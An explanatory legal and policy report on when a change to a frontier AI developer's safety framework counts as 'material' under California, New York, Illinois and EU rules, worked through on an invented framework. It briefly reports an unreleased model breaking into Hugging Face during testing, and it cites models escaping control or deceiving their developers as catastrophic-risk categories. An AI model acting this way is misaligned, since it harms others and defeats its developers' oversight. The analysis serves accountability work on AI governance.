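# What counts as a material change to a frontier AI safety framework

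## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the duties a change can trigger

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Most of the largest publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will look for catastrophic dangers in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers revise these documents often, and laws in California, New York and Illinois now require them to publish any "material modification", so whether an edit is material affects who learns of it and how soon.

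Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, reports that sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one, four more joined later, and twelve had published by December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for the frontier AI rules that followed in California, New York and the European Union.

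California's SB 53 supplies the most useful definitions. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, must have a framework, defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,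 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. Six parts turn that promise into something a company can follow.

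A safety framework first lists its risk domains, the kinds of danger the developer looks for. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to METR. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains, called "Tracked Categories". Google DeepMind's list also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

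Within each domain, the developer sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it must strengthen its protections or stop. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the entire engineering or synthesis process for a threat without human intervention. OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model that reaches High, and for one that reaches Critical it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

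Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold, and their timing matters as much as their content. Some developers run them after training has used a set amount of additional computing power, while others run them at set time intervals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes Microsoft's commitment to re-evaluate at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools that arrive after the main training run.

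Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model, through filters or monitoring. Developers describe the first kind more precisely. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks for the risk-management group SaferAI. They calculated that a company that copied the best clause any rival had on each criterion would score 74% for security against theft and escape, and 40% for safeguards in deployment.

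Decision rules set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Many of these rules leave room for discretion. Developers write that they "may consider" a pause, and OpenAI's leadership can accept any remaining risk.

A framework's governance rules cover who runs the tests, who reviews the results, who can object, and how the company amends the framework. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the leadership, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

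A change to a framework can only be identified by comparing it with an earlier version, the baseline, so vague commitments make changes harder to identify. If a developer promises in the baseline to keep risk "acceptable" but doesn't define unacceptable risk, it can change its practice considerably without changing the text. Stelling and colleagues gave frameworks overall scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and vague commitments were one of their main criticisms.

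### Why developers revise them

Developers revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026, and the framework had reached version 3.4 by 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

Some revisions come from experience. Anthropic attributed version 3.0 to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years of use. Other revisions follow a new capability or an accident. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes both as background to a rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026. It reports that OpenAI's Astra model, then unreleased, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack, and that another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had underestimated what the second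 model could do, so it had not been monitoring it. Legal requirements also prompt changes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with Californian and EU requirements.

Cost and competition also put pressure on frameworks, often in the other direction. OpenAI's new monitoring samples every token (each small unit of text a model processes) and adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, so a developer under pressure has a standing reason to narrow the set of models that need it. Safety work can also cause delays. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Some developers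 make allowance for competition in the framework itself. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided, according to The Decoder, that overall risk does not increase.

Outsiders usually cannot tell from the new text which of these reasons led to a change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented that year's revision as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements, but the experts in Fortune's (2025) coverage disagreed about it. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a changelog (a dated list of what changed between versions) and reasons for the changes, observers cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments. They also caution that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes.

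Putting every edit through the same procedure would avoid having to decide what is material, but it would either delay urgent fixes or make important changes easy to miss. If each edit needs a vote of a board that meets quarterly, a developer that finds in April that one of its tests misses an obvious route to harm may have to keep the bad test until July. The developer also learns to put less detail in the document, since it will have to bring any later change to the board. If each edit needs only a line in a changelog, the removal of a promise to halt development sits in the same list as a repaired link. Smaller losses are even easier to miss, such as the change from "would" to "may" in one revision that Stelling and colleagues compared line by line. A changelog entry for every edit is still worth having because it takes minutes, but it shouldn't be the only duty.

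### Three kinds of heavier duty

Most schemes therefore reserve stricter requirements for material changes. The main options are approval at a higher level, public notice, and filing with an authority. They serve different people at different times, and a definition of "material" that works for one can work badly for another.

Approval means that someone above the drafters, typically the board, must agree before a change takes effect. Magic, a developer of coding models, requires its board to approve any increase in its thresholds, with input from outside security and safety advisers. Approval is meant to stop a bad change before it takes effect, so people must be able to apply the definition of a material change to a draft, before anyone has seen the consequences. A sensible test is whether the change could reduce protection, since this lets a developer add a safeguard without waiting for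 the board.

The same question is too narrow for public notice. Notice lets customers, employees, researchers and legislators compare the versions, object, or change how far they rely on the company, but it doesn't normally block the change. They have reason to care about a tightened threshold as well as a loosened one, if only because one company's stricter commitment is evidence against a rival's claim that such a commitment is impractical. California's duty is a notice duty, which requires the developer to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

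Filing a framework gives it to a body that can check or enforce it, and that body may see things the public does not. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the EU AI Act, supply their frameworks to the European AI Office. The public gets only summaries, and only under limited conditions, which CSET criticizes. In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which are exempt from the state's public records law, according to AGORA's text of the statute. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A change in how a company guards its model weights could therefore be something an authority needs to see but the public should see only in part.

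An enforcing authority, unlike most of the public, also needs to know which text was in force on which day. A large developer in California must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. So even a harmless rewording of a commitment may be worth filing, although it doesn't merit a long board discussion and few readers would care about it.

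The consequences of misclassifying a change also depend on the duty. A developer that treats a trivial edit as material loses a few hours if it has to give notice and perhaps weeks if it needs approval. If it wrongly treats a change as trivial, it may face a penalty where the duty is filing or, as in California, legally required notice. Where a penalty is possible, there is a strong case for a definition that lets developers tell in advance which changes are material, even if it leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

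### Three tests of materiality

Lawmakers and regulators can define a material change in three broad ways. A reader-based test treats a change as material if a reasonable reader would consider it important to a decision, such as whether to invest in the company or rely on its models. Securities law works this way. An effect-based test treats a change as material if it alters, or could alter, how well the document protects against harm, as in nuclear and drug regulation. A listed-subject test treats a change as material if it touches a subject on a fixed list, such as thresholds or safeguards. In California, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that every framework must address, but the statute does not use them to define a material modification. If it did, almost any substantive edit would count, because the subjects range from thresholds and mitigations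 to "internal governance practices".

### An invented framework and five edits

The tests are easier to compare on a fixed set of examples. The framework and the edits here are invented.

Version 1.0 of the imaginary developer's framework covers two risk domains, biology and cyberattack. A model reaches the biology threshold when it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer runs its evaluations each time the computing power used in training has grown fourfold since the last round. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer can't release it until misuse filters and stronger security for the weights are in place. The Frontier Risk Team runs the evaluations and reports to the chief executive. The developer applies each edit separately to version 1.0, which serves as the baseline.

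1. The developer corrects a spelling mistake. This is an editorial change, one that leaves every commitment, threshold and procedure as it was.

2. The Frontier Risk Team becomes the Model Safety Group. The staff, powers and reporting line stay the same, though a reader who sees only the new name has no way of knowing that.

3. Evaluations move from the compute trigger to a six-month schedule. Whether this means more testing or less depends on the pace of training. If computing power quadruples every three months, the company goes from about four rounds a year to two. If it quadruples once a year, the company goes from one round to two, and it also catches gains from new tools that a compute trigger would miss. In either case a model that improves sharply just after a scheduled round can go almost six months without another.

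4. The biology threshold rises from help to novices to help to experts. The wording needs care, because help to experts is not always the higher bar. On the scale in Microsoft's framework, some assistance to an expert with a *known* threat counts as only a medium risk, below meaningful help to a less skilled person. In the invented edit the new threshold is meaningful help to an expert in making a *new* biological weapon, roughly the distance between OpenAI's High and Critical. A model that can coach a novice through a known weapon, but cannot help an expert invent one, needed filters and stronger security under version 1.0. After the edit the framework requires neither.

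5. The developer adds a third risk domain, harmful manipulation, with its own threshold and evaluations. The text on biology and cyberattack stays as it was, so on paper the framework only gains commitments. The same team now has three domains to test, and the edit comes with no new staff.

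## "Material modification" in the laws of California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) introduced the 30-day duty to publish and justify a "material modification", and New York and Illinois adopted its sentence nearly word for word. None of the three states defines the phrase, so its meaning has to come from the words around it, the history of the bill and the purpose of the law.

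### California's four duties

Four duties in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code relate to framework changes. Subdivision (a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website.

Paragraph (a)(6) requires the framework to describe how the developer revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". A developer that has no such criteria seems to have none to describe. Even a developer with detailed criteria need not say which updates it considers material, because the criteria cover when to revise the framework, not which revisions deserve an explanation. For example, it could promise to revise the framework after every serious incident without saying which of those revisions would be material.

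The same paragraph is stricter about changes to models. When a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model, it must publish a transparency report, which covers the model's intended uses and, for large developers, its risk assessments. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. So the Legislature let developers set the threshold for models, as long as they disclose it, but didn't do the same for changes to the framework. A court could infer that a developer's own view of which framework changes are material deserves no special weight. The inference isn't strong, since the drafters may not have considered the question.

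Paragraph (b)(1) requires the developer to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After the review, the developer may leave the framework unchanged, and it doesn't have to tell anyone if it does. Paragraph (b)(2) contains the 30-day duty.

Summaries of the law can blur the yearly review and the 30-day duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm alert, says frameworks "must be updated at least once a year", or whenever the developer undertakes a material modification. This wrongly suggests that developers must rewrite their frameworks every year. It also presents a material modification as the reason for an update, whereas under the statute the modification is the update, and it requires publication and a justification. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a bill tracker's page on the Illinois law, similarly misdescribes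 the duty as one to "annually update" the framework. A yearly update would produce at least one new version a year to classify, but under the actual text a framework can stay unchanged for years with no public sign that anyone has reviewed it.

### What the law leaves out

California's act doesn't define a material modification or require advance notice of one. The developer doesn't need outside approval for the change and doesn't have to file it with the state. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, but not the framework or its revisions. The developer also doesn't have to keep the old version online, mark what changed, or keep a dated record of revisions, whereas signatories to the EU's Code of Practice log every update. The act requires developers to keep only the material they redact from a published document, for five years.

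Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the forerunner of SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, a developer that materially modified its "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a framework, would have had 30 days to publish the new version and send it to the Attorney General. The protocol would have had to describe the procedure for modifying it. The developer would also have had to keep a copy, with "records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was in commercial or public use and for five years afterward. It would not have had to give reasons for a change. SB 53 dropped the requirements to send the state a copy and keep a dated record, but added a requirement to publish a justification. This helps readers learn why a threshold moved, but makes it harder for an attorney general to prove which text was in force on a given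 date.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to write their requirements objectively, and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. SB 53 only requires a description of how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. It can be hard to show that an edit to such a loose description changed anything.

The 30-day duty was nearly final before other important parts of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a draft in which the duty already included a justification. The draft required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol. Later amendments added the duty to comply with it, the yearly review and the clause on criteria that trigger updates. This may explain why the final act has no rule on which version binds the developer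 while it is preparing a new one for publication. That question matters much more once breaking the framework itself violates the act.

In a second analysis under the same title, for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection restated the 30-day duty and again did not define "material modification". By then the drafters had narrowed or refined several other definitions. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. That power concerned only the definition of a developer, so keeping it would not have let the Attorney General define a material modification.

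### What the word "material" adds

If the developer in the invented example corrects its spelling mistake or renames the Frontier Risk Team, the edit is not material under any sensible definition. The act is less clear about whether the developer must publish the edited text online.

The better reading of subdivision (a) is that a developer must publish even immaterial changes to its framework. "Write", "implement", "comply with" and "publish" all have the same object, so the framework a developer publishes must be the one it follows. Once the developer edits the text it follows, the old version on its website is no longer that framework. On this reading, the word "material" determines only whether the developer must also explain the change.

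On the rival reading, subdivision (a) requires a developer to publish its framework once, and only (b)(2) requires it to publish the framework again, so it could keep immaterial edits private. The wording of (b)(2) supports this reading, because the requirement to publish the modified framework would be unnecessary if subdivision (a) already imposed it, and courts try not to read words as redundant. The deadline also supports it. If the website always had to match the current text, a developer would have a month to publish a material change such as a raised threshold but would have to publish a corrected typo immediately.

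That result is absurd but easy to avoid. A court could treat 30 days as the limit for publishing a material change together with its reasons, and allow a reasonable time for publishing trivial edits. Paragraph (b)(2) would still have an effect, because it would set a deadline and require the justification. The rival reading is harder to fix, because unpublished immaterial edits would accumulate over several years until the text on the website no longer matched the text the company follows. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but outsiders could not check compliance with a text they had never seen. The Legislature's findings call for reporting that gives the public "timely and accurate information", which also favors publishing every change. However, section 22757.12 does not expressly settle the matter.

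If developers must publish every edit anyway, the definition of "material" matters less. A developer that classifies an edit as material must also justify it, but the act sets no standard for the justification's length or evidence, so a few honest paragraphs would probably be enough. This is a good reason to treat doubtful edits as material.

A justification carries some legal risk because the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company says it dropped a test because the results were uninformative, but its internal messages show that it did so to meet a release date, the Attorney General could use the published reason against it. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but a company that knew its stated reason was false could not rely on that exemption.

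### Which text binds before publication

During the 30 days, a developer may have a new framework that nobody outside the company has seen. Suppose that on 1 March the invented developer adopts its fourth edit, the higher biology threshold. On 10 March it releases a model that can give a novice step-by-step help in making a known biological weapon, without the safeguards that version 1.0 required. On 31 March it publishes the new framework and a justification. Whether the developer broke the law on 10 March depends on which version was "its own frontier AI framework" that day.

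The developer would argue that the new version was already binding. Paragraph (b)(2) gives a developer 30 days to publish after it "makes" a modification, so a modification can apparently exist before it is published. The Attorney General would answer that subdivision (a) requires one framework that is written, implemented, followed and published. On that reading, an unpublished text doesn't qualify, so version 1.0 bound the developer until 31 March.

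The Attorney General's answer fits the purpose of the act better and would be a small burden on a careful developer. Publishing a document takes minutes, and a developer that tightens its safeguards early will usually still be complying with the old text. The main inconvenience would be that a developer replacing one test with another might have to run both until the new text was online. The developer's argument would let a company loosen a rule, act on it and tell the public three weeks after the release. A company accused of a breach could also claim to have amended its framework the week before, and this would be hard to disprove because the act requires no dated record of revisions. But the wording of (b)(2) helps the developer, and a court might hesitate to impose a penalty when the text is this unclear.

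The transparency report narrows the gap for released models. A large developer must publish one before or at deployment, with summaries of the assessments it carried out under its framework and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. On 10 March the invented developer would have to describe steps taken under an unpublished framework or let readers assume that it had followed version 1.0, which could be materially misleading. The report is due only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, so a company could change its rules for models it uses only internally and rely on the change for up to a month without disclosing it.

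It is also unclear when the 30 days begin. SB 1047 would have counted them from "the modification". SB 53 omits those words, although the natural reading is that the period starts when the developer makes the change. If a board approves a new framework on 1 March to take effect on 1 May, either date could be when the developer made the modification. If the period starts on approval, the developer must publish by 31 March, a month before the change takes effect, which would give the public advance notice that the act doesn't otherwise require. If it starts on the effective date, the deadline is 31 May.

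### Narrow and broad readings of "material"

The act uses "material" and related words in several other places, and these uses support different tests. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or enormous damage. A model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". In these passages, the word refers to the size of a danger. Under the same meaning, a change to a framework would be material if it noticeably affected the chance of a catastrophe, which is an effect-based test.

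The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements supports a reader-based test. Under that ban, as in securities law, a statement is material if it would matter to someone relying on it.

The phrase appears once more, in the plural, in the definition of a frontier model. To decide whether a model has passed 10^26 operations, a developer must count the computing power used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, and reinforcement learning is training through rewards. Both count as material modifications here, whether they make the model more dangerous or safer. If the phrase means the same thing for frameworks, any substantive change is material, whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

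The contrast with "substantially modified" also suggests that "material" sets a fairly low bar and covers smaller changes than "substantial". Slight fine-tuning adds to a model's computing total as a material modification, but it need not produce the "substantially modified version" that requires a new transparency report. The drafters used both words loosely, however, which weakens this argument.

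These passages can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, a change is material only if it could weaken protection against catastrophic risk. On the broad reading, a change is material if it alters the developer's commitments on any of the ten subjects in subdivision (a), for better or worse.

Under both readings, the invented example's spelling correction and new team name are not material, and its higher biology threshold is. The readings differ on the move from compute-triggered evaluations to a six-month schedule. Under the broad reading, this is clearly material because it changes how the developer assesses its models. Under the narrow reading, the answer depends on how fast the developer trains. Outsiders usually don't know that, so they would need to see a justification to tell whether the developer had to provide one.

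Under the act, a framework deals only with catastrophic risks, and much of the new risk domain, harmful manipulation, falls outside the act's definition of those. The developer could argue that the new chapter is part of its published document but not of the framework as the act defines it, so adding the chapter, or deleting it a year later, is not a modification under the act. That argument would be harder to make if the new work took staff away from biology and cyberattack, which the act plainly covers.

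Section 5 of SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the main purpose in the findings is transparency. That supports the broad reading. A developer facing a penalty would have a reasonable complaint that an undefined phrase doesn't give fair warning of what the law requires, but that complaint doesn't favor the narrow reading. The broad reading is much easier to apply in advance, because a developer can compare two versions of its framework and look for changed commitments. Under the narrow reading, it has to estimate how an edit will affect the risk of a catastrophe.

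By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review doesn't cover the phrase "material modification". Section 22757.14 requires the department to consider whether people can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those would also be good criteria for defining a material modification, and the broad reading does better than the narrow one on all of them.

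### New York gives an office power to write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law but now follows it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment's sentence on material modifications matches California's apart from small differences of form.

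The baseline should be somewhat firmer in New York. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. The extra detail gives readers more to compare a revised version against. However, the New York bill has no liberal-construction clause to support a broad reading.

The larger difference is that New York's amendment creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorizes it to adopt regulations to implement the act "as needed". This power very probably includes defining a material modification, since defining a statute's undefined terms is an ordinary part of implementing it. The office could, for instance, list changes that always count, such as a new threshold or the removal of a safeguard, but it could not use a definition to rewrite the duty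 itself, for example by deciding that no change is ever material.

Under the bill, the office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". It could therefore require developers to file their frameworks, which the 30-day sentence does not. A rule requiring developers to get approval before changing a framework would be much harder to defend, because approval is neither reporting nor publication.

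New York also uses "material" in a duty that California doesn't have. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement that gives their names, addresses, main owners and contact people. They must renew it every two years, when ownership of a frontier model changes hands, or when there is a "material change" to the information, whichever comes first. A new five-percent shareholder could be a material change without affecting the risk of a catastrophe, so "material" here has to mean something like "important to the people who use the statement". That gives some support to judging changes to frameworks by their importance to readers, though a filing about ownership and a plan for preventing mass casualties serve very different readers.

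A New York definition could affect companies well beyond the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models in all three states. A company that publishes one framework for the whole country is unlikely to keep a separate list of material changes for each state. If New York adopts the broadest definition, the company will find it simplest to use it everywhere. A California court would not have to follow New York's definition, but might find it useful.

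### Illinois brings in an auditor

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same 30-day duty and adds only that the developer must publish on its website. The duties to have a framework and to publish its material modifications begin on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect.

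From that date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, it must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines compliance with all of section 10, including the duty to publish and justify material modifications, and so has to decide which changes were material. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor could therefore compare the framework staff followed at a given time with the one on the website at that time, which outsiders in the other two states can't do.

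The audit report must describe any "material deviations" from the requirements of section 10, explain them and recommend improvements. A deviation is a failure to do what the law requires, while a modification is a change to the framework's text. If a developer ignores its own threshold for one model without changing the text, it has deviated from the duty to comply with its framework but has not modified the framework. If it changes the threshold and never publishes the change, it has both modified the framework and deviated from the law's requirements.

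Small failures can go unreported under this wording, because an auditor must report only material deviations from a duty that itself applies only to material modifications. If a developer publishes a modest but material change on time but forgets the justification, the auditor may think the omission too minor to count as a material deviation, although the Attorney General could still treat it as a violation.

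Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Over time these reports could become the best public record of how professionals interpret "material modification", though they won't bind courts, and auditors from different firms may disagree. The act limits one source of bias by prohibiting financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and payments that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

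Illinois also requires developers to provide an ownership statement and to renew it every year and whenever a frontier model is transferred or there is a "material change". That duty begins on 1 January 2027, so the first official interpretation of "material" in Illinois may well concern ownership statements.

### Penalties and enforcement

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
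| Framework duty | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Power to define the phrase by regulation | None in SB 53 | General rulemaking power | No express power in the act's sections on developers |
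| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |

In all three states, the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. A developer can incur it by failing to publish a required document, failing to follow its own framework, or making a prohibited false statement. Publishing a material change without a justification would probably count as failing to publish a "compliant document". New York originally set much higher maximums. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment reduced them from $10 million and $30 million.

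These penalties are small for large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that. The total could depend heavily on how a court counts violations, since a framework published 100 days late might be one violation or 100. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement but set no daily rate for frameworks, which suggests that a late framework is a single violation. If so, a company that has already missed the deadline has little financial reason to publish quickly.

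An attorney general also has to learn of a change before acting on it. Readers can compare published versions of a framework, but only insiders will know about an edit that the company never published. California bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation of the act to the Attorney General. These employees are the most likely to notice that the working version of a framework no longer matches the public one. The drafters removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed. Illinois protects the same group of employees, and the New York bill has no equivalent section.

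SB 53 gives no state agency the power to define a material modification, so unless the Legislature defines the phrase first, a California court would have to interpret it in a case brought by the Attorney General. Researchers, rival companies and others who read frameworks most closely cannot bring such a case in any of the three states. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty.

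Federal law could also displace the duty, though how it could do so differs by state. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. California and New York also let developers follow an approved federal standard in place of state rules, but only for reporting safety incidents. Illinois has a wider exception. Its emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, and a developer that follows one of them counts as complying with the Illinois act "to the extent that" it meets the federal requirements. A federal standard could qualify without containing any rule on changes to a framework. A developer might then claim that it no longer had to publish or justify such changes in Illinois, and the state would reply that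 following a federal rule on incidents does not meet a separate duty about frameworks.

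## The EU Code of Practice, which logs every update

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice log every update to their framework, give a reason for each one, and show the new text to a regulator within days, so they don't need to decide first whether a change is material. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer has to make that decision to know whether it must explain the change.

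### The Code's legal standing

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models on the EU market. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The Safety and Security Chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides that detail.

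Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods. However, the Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company that logs every update could still break the law. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it calls it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies with the Act.

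The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed the Code, so it must still comply with Article 55 but hasn't promised to log its updates. Many of the other signatories are small. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the safety chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, so the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, probably receives far fewer than 21 frameworks.

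The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's market access, and fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

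These penalties apply to breaches of the Act. A missing changelog would probably be a gap in a signatory's evidence of compliance, and would not be an offense on its own.

### How an update reaches the AI Office

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a changelog for "any update of the Framework". The signatory must describe how and why the framework changed, and add a version number and the date. The Code doesn't define "update", so a company could argue that correcting a typo isn't one. But "any" is broad, and logging a correction takes little time.

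Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to each update to its framework within five business days of the update being "confirmed". Samwald and colleagues define a confirmed update as one that "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company sets those procedures, and Measure 1.1 requires its framework to describe the update process, including how the company determines that an update is confirmed. The Code doesn't specify who must approve an update, so a board vote or a safety officer's signature could be enough if the framework provides for it.

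California's law leaves unclear whether its period starts when a company approves a change or when the change takes effect. Under the Code, the five-day period starts at the last required approval, so the AI Office may see an updated framework weeks before it takes effect.

The company has some control over when the period starts, because it could put off the final approval while its staff already work from the draft. It would then be departing from its confirmed framework and would have to record that in its next assessment. A framework might also let the safety team make small corrections without approval. The better reading is that such a correction is confirmed as soon as the company makes it. Otherwise a company could claim that it never has to send these corrections, and it could escape the filing duty by abolishing its approvals.

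The Code also sets a much shorter deadline than the states' 30-day rule. If the hypothetical developer raises its biology threshold on 1 March and releases a less protected model on 10 March, California's deadline for the new text and its justification is 31 March. Under the Code, the AI Office should have both by about 8 March, before the release. The Office could ask questions or use its powers under the Act, but the Code doesn't require its approval for the update.

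Measure 1.1 might prevent the release, because it requires signatories to have confirmed "the Framework" at least two weeks before they place a model on the market. If this applies to every version, the new threshold could govern a release on 10 March only if the company had confirmed it by 24 February. But Measure 1.1 is about creating a framework, so the rule may cover only the first version. In that case, a company could confirm a looser threshold the day before a release and tell the AI Office several days after the release.

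### Where the Code uses "material"

The Code's materiality test applies to events that could undermine a framework, not to edits to its text. Signatories must reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined".

Samwald and colleagues give three examples of such grounds. The first is that the company is about to change how it develops models in a way that could foreseeably make the risk from one of them unacceptable. The second is that a serious incident or near miss, involving the company's own model or a similar one from another company, has shown that the risk is probably unacceptable already. The third is that the risks have changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new abilities.

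In all of these cases the framework can stay as it was. Suppose users find a reliable way around the invented developer's misuse filters. Version 1.0 still requires the filters, but they no longer provide the protection the developer counted on, so the developer must reassess the framework. California's 30-day duty would not apply, because the framework has not been modified.

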